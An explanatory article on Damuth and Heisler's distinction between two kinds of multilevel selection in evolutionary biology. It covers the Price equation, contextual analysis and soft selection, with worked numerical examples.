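# Damuth and Heisler's two kinds of multilevel selection

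## Natural selection when small units live inside larger ones

Multilevel selection is natural selection in a population whose members live inside larger units, such as cells in animals, bees in colonies or organisms in species, when the larger units also affect what evolves. In 1988 the biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler pointed out that their colleagues used the term for two different things. In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), belonging to a group affects how well its members reproduce. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), the groups themselves die out or found new groups. Biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether these are two processes in nature or two ways of describing one process.

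### Why selection is not tied to organisms

Most of the literature starts from three principles that Lewontin set out in *The Units of Selection* (1970) as the logical skeleton of Darwin's theory:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Fitness differences: the different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heritability: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

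A population evolves while all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. The third is that fitness itself is heritable. The philosopher of biology Bourrat writes in *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection* that nearly all versions of the scheme instead require the varying trait to be heritable, which is how most people now use the term "Lewontin's conditions".

The conditions for natural selection require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture instead of genes. Nor do they require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. They also aren't limited to organisms. Lewontin replaced "individual" with "population", read "phenotype" as the distribution of phenotypes within a population, and got a description of how one population can increase its share of a species. An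 entity needs some way of producing more of its kind, and, as the philosopher Okasha (2012) points out in *Emergence, Hierarchy, and Top-Down Causation in Evolutionary Biology*, entities of many sizes have one. Cells divide, genes replicate, groups split and species give rise to new species. The principle applies even to single molecules. In test-tube experiments that Lewontin reports, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues grew RNA in the presence of a chemical that hinders its copying. Without the chemical, the original RNA and a mutant both doubled every minute, but with it the original doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0, so the mutant took over.

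Selection can act on a kind of entity and still be weak at that level. Lewontin gave two reasons to expect selection to weaken as the units get larger. Small units such as organelles pass on their information nearly intact, while sexual organisms reshuffle theirs and populations pass theirs on even less faithfully. Larger units also turn over more slowly, and many organisms live and die in the time it takes one population to appear and vanish.

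### Particles and collectives

Particles are the small units, and collectives are the larger units that contain them. For example, particles might be organisms in social groups, cells in multicellular bodies, or species in ecosystems. The terms are relative, so a cell is a particle within an animal and a collective with respect to its genes. Not every step in the textbook hierarchy from molecule to ecosystem gives such a pair. Eronen and Ramsey, in *What are the 'Levels' in Levels of Selection?*, reserve the terms for cases where both the parts and the wholes take part in interactions that affect their fitness. They note that many traditional levels, such as organs and tissues, do not fit.

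Collectives have characters of their own, which can be aggregate or emergent. The average running speed of a deer herd is aggregate because it is calculated from the speeds of the individual deer. The division of labour in an insect colony is emergent because it arises from the differing bodies and activities of many insects and can't be obtained by summing or averaging over them. Although the distinction is intuitive, emergent characters depend on the parts just as aggregate ones do, and Okasha calls the question of where exactly to draw the line "rather tricky".

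### The Price equation

George Price published the standard equation for selection in *Selection and Covariance* (1970), the same year as Lewontin's article. He wrote it for gene frequencies, but the version below works for any measurable character and takes only a few lines to derive.

Take a population of n entities. Entity i has character value zᵢ and leaves wᵢ offspring. Divide wᵢ by the population's average number of offspring to get its relative fitness ωᵢ, which by construction averages 1. The offspring of i have the average character zᵢ + Δzᵢ, so that Δzᵢ is the amount by which they depart from their parent. Parents with more offspring weigh more in the next generation, whose mean character is therefore

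z̄′ = (1/n) Σ ωᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ).

Subtract the parents' mean z̄ and separate the terms:

Δz̄ = [(1/n) Σ ωᵢzᵢ − z̄] + (1/n) Σ ωᵢΔzᵢ.

Because ω averages 1, the bracket equals the mean of the product ωz minus the product of the two means, which is the definition of a covariance. Hence

Δz̄ = Cov(ωᵢ, zᵢ) + E(ωᵢΔzᵢ),

where E stands for the average over the population.

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when entities with more of the character also leave more offspring. The transmission term is the average change in the character from parent to offspring, with each parent weighted by its fitness. It is zero when offspring copy their parents exactly. Suppose four zebras have 1, 2, 3 and 4 stripes and leave 1, 2, 3 and 4 offspring. If the offspring copy their parents exactly, the mean rises from 2.5 stripes to 3, and the covariance equals this increase of 0.5. If each zebra's offspring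 instead average half a stripe fewer than their parent, the transmission term is −0.5 and the mean stays at 2.5, even though selection is as strong as before.

The link to Lewontin's conditions becomes visible when one rewrites the equation with a measure of heritability, h², the slope that relates offspring character to parental character. Bourrat, following Okasha, obtains

Δz̄ = h² β Var(zᵢ) + E(Δzᵢ),

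on the assumption that fitness is uncorrelated with whatever the slope fails to capture. Here β is the slope of relative fitness on the character, and the last term is now an unweighted average. Each factor in the product matches one condition: there must be variance, the slope β must not be zero, and h² must be positive. In the zebra example β is 0.4 and the variance 1.25, which gives the half stripe again.

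The derivation makes no reference to genes or living things. Price gave the example of students whose chance of passing a course depends on their IQ. If the course leaves their IQs unchanged, the covariance gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enrol and those who pass. The equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of fitness, mean and covariance, so it holds whatever happens. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020) accepts the comparison in *Price's equation made clear* but replies that somebody learning the game needs to be told this. In Gardner's view, the equation defines selection, and predicting what a particular population will do requires a further model with its own assumptions.

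The more serious limit for the question of levels is that covariance does not establish causation. Suppose, as Okasha does, that fast deer escape predators more often than slow ones, and that a deer's fitness depends only on its own speed. Suppose also that chance puts more fast deer in some herds than in others. Herds with many fast deer will then produce more fawns, so anyone who applies the equation to herds will find a positive selection term, even though living in a fast herd does not benefit a deer. The covariance between character and fitness among herds is a cross-level by-product, a side effect of selection among the deer.

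### Two disputes before 1988

Darwin wrote in 1871 that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat other tribes, and he called this natural selection. The modern dispute began in 1962, when the zoologist Wynne-Edwards argued that animal populations limit their own numbers and so avoid exhausting their food. Selection among individuals seems unable to produce such restraint, just as each depositor does better by withdrawing money from a shaky bank even though the bank fails if everybody does it. Wynne-Edwards therefore explained the restraint by selection between populations. George C. Williams replied in 1966 that selection among individuals explained many of the supposed group adaptations, that benefits to relatives explained others, and that populations did not regulate their own numbers. Lewontin largely agreed, but described two cases in which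 whole populations did seem to be selected. One was the t gene of house mice, which gets into about 85 per cent of the sperm of males with one copy and sterilises males with two, so a small group whose only males have two copies dies out. The other was the myxoma virus, released in Australia to kill rabbits. Each infected rabbit holds a population of virus, and mosquitoes carry the virus only from living rabbits. The strains that killed fastest therefore destroyed their own populations before they could spread, and the virus grew milder.

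During the 1960s and 1970s, most biologists grew suspicious of group selection. William Hamilton had shown in 1964 that altruism can spread if the fitness the recipient gains, multiplied by its relatedness to the altruist, exceeds the fitness the altruist loses. This process, kin selection, seemed to make group selection unnecessary. In 1975 David Sloan Wilson revived the debate with models in which organisms form temporary groups, affect one another's fitness, and disperse every generation. Altruists do worse than selfish members of their own group, but groups with many altruists contribute more offspring to the next generation, so altruism can increase overall. Wilson called this group selection, while John Maynard Smith saw only individual selection, with the group as part of each organism's environment. Okasha remarks in *The Units and Levels of Selection* that authors in this field often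 agree on the biological facts of a case but disagree about the unit of selection. The meaning of a group's success had also changed without anyone noticing. For Lewontin, a population survived if it had not gone extinct, however few members remained, and reproduced by budding off new colonies. Wilson's groups do not bud off new groups, and their success is measured by the number of organisms they produce.

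Palaeontologists meanwhile had a largely separate debate about species. In the 1970s, Niles Eldredge, Stephen Jay Gould and Steven Stanley proposed that some long trends in the fossil record come from differences in how often species split or go extinct, rather than from the adaptation of organisms within them. A species' fitness, on this account, is the number of daughter species it can expect to leave. Elisabeth Vrba objected that most of the alleged examples were only "sorting". If grey squirrels drive red squirrels to extinction because each grey squirrel competes better, one species has replaced another, but selection has not acted on either species as a whole. Vrba reserved the term species selection for cases in which an emergent character of the species, such as the separation between its populations, affects its fitness. Damuth argued in 1985 that a whole species rarely faces a single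 selection pressure, because most species consist of many partly isolated populations under different local conditions. Damuth therefore proposed comparing local populations of different species instead.

### Whether there is a fact about the level

On a weak reading of "selection at a level", which Bourrat takes over from Okasha, selection operates at any level where the entities meet Lewontin's conditions. Entities meet these conditions easily. Bourrat imagines zebras that live in herds of eight and leave as many offspring as they have stripes. The zebras meet the conditions. Their cells do too, at least as a matter of accounting, because a zebra with four offspring has in effect left four copies of each of its cells. So do the herds, because three herds averaging 2, 4.5 and 6.5 stripes leave enough young to fill 2, 4.5 and 6.5 new herds, and the new herds resemble their parent herds to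 some degree even if outsiders take seven of the eight places in each. A biologist would still say that selection acts on zebras here, but the conditions cannot be the reason, since the same method can make half-zebras a level of selection.

People have drawn different conclusions from cases like this. Realism about levels is the view that there is an objective fact about which level or levels selection acts at. Realists then have to explain what that fact consists in. Vrba looked for it in emergent characters, and Okasha in a causal, not merely statistical, link between a character and fitness at the level in question.

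Conventionalism about levels is the view that descriptions of selection at different levels are equally correct and no fact decides between them. Its best-known image is Richard Dawkins's 1982 comparison of the choice between organisms and genes to a Necker cube, a line drawing that can be seen as a box from above or from below. Many authors call this position pluralism, but Bourrat avoids the word as ambiguous. It can also refer to the view that some cases of selection have a factual level and others do not, which this report calls local pluralism. Okasha gives a reason for taking local pluralism seriously. He suggests that "no fact of the matter" may be a tenable verdict where a group's fitness is just the average fitness of its members, but not where it is the number of new groups that the group leaves.

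The choice affects what biologists may conclude about adaptation. If fast herds succeed only because fast deer do, then the herd has no adaptation for speed, and it is a mistake to look for features that evolved for the good of the herd. A realist can say that this mistake is about causes, but a thoroughgoing conventionalist has to accept that the herd-level description is as correct as the deer-level one, though perhaps less useful.

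## What Damuth and Heisler proposed in 1988

By the 1980s, students of group selection and students of species selection shared most of their vocabulary. Both held that selection could act on units larger than organisms, and both had to deal with selection at several levels at once. Damuth and Heisler saw that the two camps wanted to explain different things and had different data. Biologists who studied group selection usually wanted to know how a trait of organisms, such as altruism, could spread among animals that live in groups. They studied living animals, so they could in principle count each one's offspring. Palaeontologists wanted to know why one kind of species had become more numerous than another. Fossils give rough dates for when species appeared and died out, but they almost never show how many young a particular animal left.

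Gould had already admitted in 1982 that the terminology was "plagued with a central confusion", and he took some of the blame, in remarks that Mayo and Gilinsky (1987) quote in *Models of Group Selection*. Some authors spoke of species selection whenever one kind of species outlasted another, whatever the cause. Others kept the term for cases in which selection acted on species themselves as units. Damuth and Heisler made a broader complaint. In a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), they blamed a failure to distinguish people's goals in studying multilevel selection, both for "needless controversy" and for keeping the two traditions from joining up.

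### What each approach counts

In MLS1, a particle's fitness is the number of offspring particles it leaves, and the collective it belongs to can raise or lower this number. For example, two identical deer may leave different numbers of fawns because one lives in a herd that spots wolves sooner. Biologists use MLS1 to explain changes in the population of particles, such as a rise in the proportion of altruists from 20 to 30 per cent.

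Collectives also have a fitness in MLS1, but only a derived one, which Okasha calls collective fitness1. It is the number of offspring particles that a collective contributes, either in total or per member. The review of Okasha's *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the per-member version, in which a collective's fitness is the average fitness of its particles. The choice makes no difference when all collectives start at the same size, but otherwise it can change which collective ranks as fitter. A herd of 20 deer that leaves 40 fawns contributes more in total than a herd of 10 that leaves 30, but it leaves only two fawns per member, while the smaller herd leaves three.

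In MLS2, the biologist also counts collectives. Collective fitness2 is the number of offspring collectives that a collective produces. A group that dies out before founding another has a fitness2 of zero, and a group that survives longer has more time to found new ones. The biologist explains a change in the population of collectives, such as a rise in the proportion of snail species whose larvae settle close to their parents.

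Bourrat (2016), in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis*, distinguishes MLS1 from MLS2 by the units used to measure fitness. In MLS1, particle fitness and collective fitness have the same unit, usually offspring particles. In MLS2, they have different units, usually offspring particles for particles and offspring collectives for collectives. Converting between these units requires knowing how many particles go into a new collective.

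The two approaches also require different things of the collectives. In MLS1, collectives don't have to reproduce, and Wilson's temporary groups do not. A group only has to last long enough to affect how its members fare. In MLS2, collectives must have parents and offspring, and an observer must be able to tell which old collective a new one came from. If migrants from five groups form a sixth, it is unclear which of the five counts as its parent. New collectives must also resemble their parents if selection among collectives is to have a lasting effect, which is Lewontin's condition of heritability applied to collectives.

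### Two collectives that change places

The two counts can rank the same collectives differently. In a small example, collectives X and Y have 10 particles each. All the particles in X are of one type and all those in Y are of another, and offspring always have their parent's type. X leaves 40 offspring particles, which form two new collectives. Y leaves 30, which form three. The parents then die.

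| | Particles before | Particles after | Collectives before | Collectives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's type | 10 (50%) | 40 (57%) | 1 (50%) | 2 (40%) |
| Y's type | 10 (50%) | 30 (43%) | 1 (50%) | 3 (60%) |

X has the higher fitness1, both in total (40 to 30) and on average per member (4 to 3). Y has the higher fitness2, with three offspring collectives to X's two. So even if two biologists agree about every birth and death, the one who tracks particles will report that X's type is spreading, while the one who tracks collectives will report that it is declining.

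The counts come apart because the new collectives differ in size. If a collective leaves C offspring collectives with an average of s particles in each, it leaves

N = C × s

offspring particles. For X this is 2 × 20 = 40, and for Y it is 3 × 10 = 30. Y is ahead on C, but X's new collectives are so much larger that X is ahead on N.

If every collective has exactly 10 particles, s is the same for all of them and N is always ten times C, so the parent that leaves more particles also leaves more collectives. X's 40 offspring would fill four collectives and Y's 30 would fill three, giving X's type 57 per cent of both the particles and the collectives. The averages per member would also agree, because the parents are the same size too. Collectives can vary somewhat in size without reversing the ranking. It reverses only if the ratio of the sizes is greater than the ratio of the numbers. Y founds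 one and a half times as many collectives as X, so X's new collectives must be more than one and a half times as large as Y's. At 15 particles each, X's two collectives would hold 30 particles, the same total as Y's three.

### Earlier versions of the distinction

Bourrat credits Damuth and Heisler with the first clear statement of the distinction between two kinds of multilevel selection, but adds that similar distinctions appear in earlier work. In palaeontology, Arnold and Fristrup (1982) argued in *The Theory of Evolution by Natural Selection* that alleles, organisms and species all branch, persist for a time and pass on their characters, so the logic of selection applies to each of them. They extended Price's equation to several levels and pointed out that choosing a single measure of evolutionary change restricts how selection at other levels can appear. If one counts only organisms,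 for instance, the extinction of a group appears as a number of organisms that left no descendants. Mayo and Gilinsky trace a version of Damuth and Heisler's distinction to the same article, which separates an effect of the group on individual fitness from "selection between groups as units".

The philosopher Elliott Sober worked out one of the two kinds in detail in a 1984 book. On Sober's account, group selection occurs when belonging to a group with a certain property helps the organisms in it to survive and reproduce. The property has to benefit at least one member and harm none. Sober imagined populations that each consist of people of a single height, where a person's fitness depends on the group's average height and not on their own. He held that selection in this case favours groups for their average height. Sober stated that groups need not die out or found colonies, so his definition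 belongs with MLS1. He discussed the other kind only briefly, in the book's last chapter.

Mayo, a philosopher, and Gilinsky, a geologist, came closest. A year before Damuth and Heisler, they distinguished a group's "group-individual fitness", the average fitness of its members, from its "group-group fitness", the average number of new groups it produces. Their type I models explain differences in the first, and their type II models explain differences in the second. They defined both fitnesses as averages over many hypothetical repetitions, which guards against mistaking luck for selection. In the example of X and Y, a single run that ends with two collectives against three could easily be due to chance.

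Mayo and Gilinsky also had an example in which the rankings reverse. Flying beetles have more offspring each than flightless beetles, but a group of flightless beetles founds 100 new groups on average and a group of flying beetles only 10. If the parent groups are of equal size and all the offspring end up in new groups, the new flightless groups must be less than a tenth the size of the new flying ones. In Sober's example of tall people, by contrast, a group that reaches a certain size sends out its surplus members to found another. Tall groups grow faster and therefore found more groups, so the two counts agree, much as they do when every collective has 10 particles. Mayo and Gilinsky concluded that the extra groups in such a case merely result from the extra people.

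Mayo and Gilinsky wanted to use the distinction to test for genuine group selection. They argued that type I models do not identify a group-level process distinct from ordinary selection among organisms, while type II models sometimes do. Damuth and Heisler, by contrast, regarded both approaches as legitimate.

### Two approaches to one situation

Damuth and Heisler claimed that MLS1 and MLS2 are both aspects of any multilevel situation, and that neither covers the whole process of multilevel selection. Lewontin's house mice, for example, live in small groups that die out when the t gene makes all the males sterile. Sober described this in MLS1 terms, saying that the females leave no young because of the group they belong to, although an identical female elsewhere would breed normally. Lewontin described the same event in MLS2 terms, as the extinction of a population. Somebody predicting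 how common the t gene will be among mice needs to know what happens to the females, but predicting which kinds of group will be around in fifty years requires knowing which kinds die out and which found new groups.

The claim that both aspects are present in every multilevel situation looks too strong. Wilson's temporary groups affect the fitness of their members, so they are a multilevel situation in the sense of MLS1. But they have no offspring groups, so a biologist using MLS2 has nothing to count. Assigning each group a fitness2 of zero doesn't help, because there is no selection among groups that all have the same fitness. The claim is safer for collectives that last and have identifiable descendants, as species do.

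Damuth and Heisler also argued that MLS1 is usually the better choice for studying group selection in living organisms, because such studies mostly concern traits of organisms and because field biologists can measure the fitness of individuals in different groups. A year earlier, the two had published a statistical method for such data, called contextual analysis. Species selection, in their view, is best treated as MLS2. Counting organisms would be of little help to a palaeontologist. One abundant mouse species may have more members than a hundred rare antelope species combined, but the number of mice does not explain why there are so many antelope species.

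Damuth and Heisler also argued against Vrba's requirement that species selection involve emergent characters, saying that MLS2 can explain evolutionary change without any. For example, if species with a large average body size split more often than species with a small one, and daughter species resemble their parents, species of large animals will become a larger share of all species. Average body size is an aggregate character, but Price's derivation does not depend on what sort of character z is, so the population of species changes just as it would if the character were emergent.

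This is correct as a claim about how populations of species change, but it doesn't fully answer Vrba, who was asking about causes. A covariance between average body size and the number of daughter species might be a cross-level by-product, like the covariance between a herd's average speed and the number of its fawns. Knowing whether a character is emergent doesn't tell us whether the covariance is a by-product. The average height of Sober's groups is an aggregate character, yet by stipulation it is what makes the difference to people's fitness. So Vrba's requirement seems to be a poor test for causes, and Damuth and Heisler were right to drop it, though they still needed a way to tell causes from by-products.

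Dropping the requirement also separates selection among collectives from adaptation of collectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this distinction in organisms with the peppered moth. Dark moths became more common in industrial surroundings because they did better there, but they were already in the population, and selection produced no new mechanism. Similarly, one kind of species could come to outnumber another through MLS2 even though no species has any feature that evolved for the good of the species.

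Damuth and Heisler presented MLS1 and MLS2 as two approaches an investigator can take to the same situation. The interpretation of them as two kinds of process came later, mainly through Okasha's 2006 book, though some summaries now attribute it to the 1988 paper. The difference affects whether questions about levels of selection have factual answers. Whether a process occurs in a population of mice is a matter of fact, but investigators choose an approach to suit their purposes, so two of them can take different approaches to the same population and both be right.

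### Why the effect hypothesis was hard to test

Their last argument concerned Vrba's 1980 effect hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, species differ in how often they split or die out as a side effect of characters that selection among organisms produced within each species. Vrba accepted that selection within a species cannot by itself explain everything that happens among species. She wrote that an account of how a character became established in one species does not explain why species with that character become more numerous than others. But she denied that such a trend had to involve species selection.

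Mayo and Gilinsky use a fly of the genus *Rhagoletis* to illustrate how the splitting of species could be a side effect of selection among organisms. Its maggots originally lived on hawthorn fruit, and in the nineteenth century some of them moved to apples. The entomologist Guy Bush proposed that a mutation had attracted some flies to apples. The males wait on a fruit for females to arrive, so a fly that chooses a fruit also chooses its likely mates, and the apple flies bred mostly with each other. Selection then favoured apple flies that emerged and bred earlier. It also worked against crosses between the two races, whose young would be less suited to the fruit they hatched on. Given enough time, the two races would become two species. If species with mutants of this kind split more often than species without them, it would be because each step towards a new species benefits the flies that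 take it. Mayo and Gilinsky classify such a difference in splitting rates as reducible to selection among organisms, as does Vrba.

Damuth and Heisler analysed the effect hypothesis with their two approaches and found that it requires two conditions. In MLS1 terms, the species an organism belongs to must have no effect of its own on the organism's fitness. The fitness of the organisms must also directly determine the fitness of the species, linking the particle count to the collective count. Both conditions concern the fitness of organisms, which the fossil record does not include. A palaeontologist can establish that one group of species split more often than another. To confirm the effect hypothesis, they would also have to know how many offspring individual animals left millions of years ago, and whether those animals would have left as many in a species that was, for example, more thinly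 spread. Damuth and Heisler therefore called the hypothesis untestable with palaeontological data.

They also thought it would rarely be true, because few natural situations were likely to meet such restrictive conditions. Mayo and Gilinsky's discussion of sea snails shows how the second condition can fail. Some snails have larvae that feed in open water for a long time and drift far, which keeps distant populations in genetic contact. Others have larvae that settle quickly, so a few animals that reach a new place may stay cut off and become a new species. The second kind would split more often even if its members were less fit than those of the first kind. More recently, Simpson argued in *The case for species selection* that nobody has found the covariance between organism fitness and species fitness that should exist if one caused the other.

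Mayo and Gilinsky applied their test less convincingly to extinction. They excluded it as reducible to selection among organisms because a species dies out through the deaths of its members. But a species may lose all its members at once because it lived on a single island, and the size of a species' range is not a property of any one member. Damuth and Heisler's definition of MLS2 avoids this problem because it includes extinction as well as the founding of new groups.

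The objection's force against Vrba depends on how one states the effect hypothesis. Damuth and Heisler took it to say that the *fitness* of organisms determines the fitness of species. Palaeontologists also use a weaker version, which requires only that the *character* responsible for the difference between species belong to organisms, as body size does. A larva that settles quickly is a feature of an individual snail, so the higher rate of splitting counts as an effect under the weaker version. It does not under the stronger version, because the rate does not depend on how fit the snails are, so Mayo and Gilinsky classify the case as species selection. The charge of untestability applies only to the stronger version, because fossils preserve some characters of organisms but not their fitness. The tip of a well-preserved shell, for example, often shows what kind of larva an extinct snail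 had.

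## How selection is measured under each approach

In MLS1 there is one population to explain, the population of particles, and the difficulty is to work out how much of its change is due to the collectives. Two methods dominate the literature. Both start from the single-level Price equation, which for offspring that copy their parents exactly reduces to

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z).

Here w is a particle's number of offspring, z is its character and w̄ is the average of w. Both methods split the covariance between w and z into a part for the collectives and a part for the particles, but they divide it differently.

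### The multilevel Price equation

Price published the older split in 1972. Suppose that all collectives have the same number of particles. Let Zₖ be the average character in collective k, and let Wₖ be the average number of offspring per member, which is the per-member version of collective fitness1. By the definition of covariance, within collective k

mean of wz = Covₖ(w, z) + WₖZₖ.

Average both sides over all the collectives, and the left side becomes the mean of wz in the whole population. Then subtract w̄z̄ from both sides. The left side is now Cov(w, z), and the products WₖZₖ on the right have turned into a covariance across collectives:

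w̄Δz̄ = Cov(Wₖ, Zₖ) + E[Covₖ(w, z)].

The first term is positive when collectives with more of the character produce more offspring per member. The second is the average of the covariances between character and fitness within each collective. If collectives differ in size, each must be weighted by its number of particles.

This result also follows from treating the collectives as the entities in the single-level equation. The second term is then the transmission term. If selection within a collective favours particles with less of the character, the collective's offspring particles will have a lower average than the collective had, so selection among particles appears as imperfect inheritance at the collective level.

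Wilson's temporary groups of altruists and selfish organisms show how the two terms can oppose each other. Take two groups of ten, one with eight altruists and the other with two. Let z be 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish member, and let

w = 2 − z + 5Z.

An altruist pays a cost of one offspring and adds half an offspring to everybody in its group, itself included.

| | Altruists before | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per selfish member | Altruists among the offspring |
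|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 | 6 | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Second group | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 | 3 | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Both together | 10 of 20 (50%) | 4.4 | 3.6 | 44 of 80 (55%) |

Altruists lose share in each group but still rise from 50 to 55 per cent overall, because most of them live in the group that produces more offspring. The groups average 5.2 and 2.8 offspring per member, each 1.2 away from the overall mean of 4, and their values of Z are each 0.3 away from the mean of 0.5. The between-group term is therefore 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. The covariance within each group is −0.16, so the two terms add up to 0.20. Dividing by w̄ = 4 gives the rise of 0.05.

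*Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection* (Wade 1985) derived the same split for gene frequencies and showed that it still holds when organisms migrate between groups, a case Price had left out. Wade noted that biologists commonly call a gene altruistic when its within-group term is negative and its between-group term is positive. The dispute over group selection had focused almost entirely on such genes. Wade saw no good reason for this, since breeders of farm animals and crops usually select within and between groups in the same direction, and can make faster progress that way than with either kind of selection alone.

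### Fleet herds and cross-level by-products

Okasha (2004) points out in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis* that the algebra works just as well if the investigator draws the group boundaries arbitrarily. It is therefore risky to read the first term as the amount of group selection.

Suppose the 20 organisms are deer, with eight fast deer in one herd of ten and two in the other. A fast deer leaves four fawns and a slow one leaves two, whichever herd it lives in, so w = 2 + 2z. The herds average 3.6 and 2.4 fawns per member. The within-herd term is 0.32 and the between-herd term is 0.18, so more than a third of the total of 0.50 appears to be selection between herds, even though moving a deer to the other herd would not change its number of fawns.

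In 1966, George C. Williams described this kind of case by contrasting a "herd of fleet deer" with a "fleet herd of deer". The first is a herd whose members happen to be fast, while the second would have speed as an adaptation of the herd itself. The example has only a herd of fleet deer, and its higher output is what Williams called a "fortuitous group benefit". The 0.18 is a cross-level by-product of selection among the deer.

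A defender of the Price method could insist that this is still group selection. Okasha finds the reply implausible, because biologists became interested in group selection largely because it could explain altruism, and an altruist by definition affects the fitness of others in its group.

Sober and Wilson tried to rescue the method in a 1998 book by restricting what counts as a group. They defined an organism's trait group, for a given character, as the organisms whose character affects its fitness, so its trait group for body size may differ from its trait group for parental care. The deer in the example have no trait groups for speed, so there are no groups to put into the equation and the by-product disappears. But the biologist now has to know whether herd-mates affect one another's fitness before doing the calculation, which was meant to be the way to find that out.

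### Contextual analysis

Heisler and Damuth (1987), in *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*, proposed getting the answer from the data. They took contextual analysis from the social sciences, where researchers had used it to study, for instance, how far pupils' results depend on their school. It also extends a method that Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold had published in 1983 for separating characters that affect fitness from characters that are merely correlated with them. If birds with long wings also tend to have long beaks, a regression on both characters can indicate which one makes the difference. Heisler and Damuth treated the character of an organism's group as one more character of the organism:

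w = a + b₁z + b₂Z + e.

The coefficient b₁ is the effect of a particle's own character on its fitness when the collective's average stays the same. The coefficient b₂ is the effect of the collective's average on the particle's fitness when the particle's own character stays the same. The constant a is the baseline, and e is the part of the particle's fitness that the regression doesn't predict.

To see what this implies for evolution, substitute the right-hand side for w in Cov(w, z). The constant drops out, and so does e, because a least-squares regression leaves errors that are uncorrelated with z. Since Z is the same for every member of a collective, its covariance with z equals its own variance. Hence

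w̄Δz̄ = b₂Var(Z) + b₁Var(z).

In the altruism example, b₁ is −1, b₂ is 5, Var(z) is 0.25 and Var(Z) is 0.09. The individual term is therefore −0.25 and the group term is 0.45, which again add up to 0.20. For the deer, b₂ is zero, so the individual term correctly accounts for the whole 0.50.

The Price method's between-group term, written with the same coefficients as the contextual terms, is (b₁ + b₂)Var(Z), and its within-group term is b₁[Var(z) − Var(Z)]. The two methods differ only in where they place b₁Var(Z), which is 0.18 for the deer and −0.09 for the altruists. Groups differ in their average character, so they differ in output even if group membership has no effect. The Price method counts these differences in output as selection between groups, while contextual analysis counts them as selection among individuals.

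Damuth and Heisler dropped Vrba's requirement of emergent characters, and contextual analysis gives them much of what they then needed. The group character in the regression can be something other than an average, such as plant density in a field study of the jewelweed *Impatiens capensis* that Goodnight (2005) describes in *Multilevel selection*. Biologists can therefore put both aggregate and emergent characters into the regression and find out which predict fitness beyond what the members' own characters predict.

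A nonzero b₂ does not prove that the group character is a cause. If the herd with more fast deer also lived on better pasture, b₂ would be positive even if having fast companions did not benefit a deer. Okasha therefore treats a nonzero b₂ as necessary but not sufficient for group selection. The method also fails if every group is uniform, as in Sober's example, where each population consists of people of one height. A person's own height then always equals the group's average, so no regression can separate the effects of the two.

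There is a further complication, which Bourrat discusses. Each particle contributes to its collective's average, so b₂ includes a small effect of the particle on itself. In the altruism example, the altruist gets back half an offspring of the one it pays. The "neighbour approach", which Okasha developed from work by Leonard Nunney, replaces Z with the average character of the *other* members. In groups of ten the two coefficients become

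b₁ + b₂/10 = −0.5 and (9/10)b₂ = 4.5.

Under this method, an altruist gives half an offspring to each of nine companions, at a net loss of half an offspring to itself. The individual term is now −0.125 and the neighbour term is 0.325, for the same total of 0.20. The three methods therefore give 0.36, 0.45 and 0.325 for the part of the change that comes from the group. Okasha (2004) compared the three methods in *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* and found none of them wholly satisfactory.

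### Soft selection

Soft selection is a problem for contextual analysis, much as the deer example is for the Price method. Under soft selection, every group produces the same number of offspring regardless of its members' traits. This could happen if each group has a fixed supply of food and its members compete for shares.

Okasha gives an example with 50 organisms in five groups of ten. Each group produces 20 offspring, and large organisms produce more than a proportional share of them.

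| Group | Large and small members | Large and small offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 1 | 20 and 0 |
| 2 | 8 and 2 | 20 and 0 |
| 3 | 5 and 5 | 15 and 5 |
| 4 | 2 and 8 | 10 and 10 |
| 5 | 1 and 9 | 6 and 14 |

Small organisms fall from 50 to 29 per cent of the population, a change of −0.21. Okasha uses relative fitness, so the terms in each method add up directly to this change. The Price method gives zero for selection between groups and −0.21 for selection within them. Contextual analysis gives −0.35 for individual selection and +0.14 for group selection. The group term is positive because any organism does better among small companions. For example, a large organism leaves about 2.2 offspring in the first group and 6 in the last, where more of its companions are small.

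Under soft selection, all groups are equally productive, so the Price between-group term (b₁ + b₂)Var(Z) must be zero. If the groups differ in their average character, Var(Z) is not zero, so b₂ = −b₁. Any effect of an organism's own character therefore comes with an equal and opposite effect of its group's character.

Wade held that soft selection involves no group selection, because a group's gene frequency does not affect its productivity. This fits Lewontin's principle that selection among entities requires them to differ in fitness. Goodnight, who had analysed soft selection with two colleagues in 1992, accepts the result of contextual analysis and says that soft selection combines individual and group selection. A single glossary entry in Gardner's *Group Selection* (2017) defines between-group selection as either the effect of the group character on individual fitness or the effect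 of fitness differences between groups.

In 2004 Okasha sided with contextual analysis and used the distinction between MLS1 and MLS2 to explain why its result seems odd. Lewontin's principle holds if a group's fitness is its number of offspring groups, but the two methods give different answers on whether it holds if a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. By 2006 he was more doubtful. He thought the Price equation gets soft selection intuitively right and contextual analysis gets it wrong, though he still called contextual analysis "on balance preferable".

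Bourrat argues that neither method gets soft selection right. A Price term of zero may result from two effects that cancel, one from the members' own characters and one from the collective's. To argue against contextual analysis, he imagines two collectives with the same average shade of grey but different mixtures of black, grey and white particles. Black particles leave an average of four offspring in the first collective and five in the second, while white particles leave two in the first and one in the second. A black particle from each collective would have the same shade (z) and the same collective average (Z). If z and Z were the only causes of fitness, the same causes would be producing different effects.

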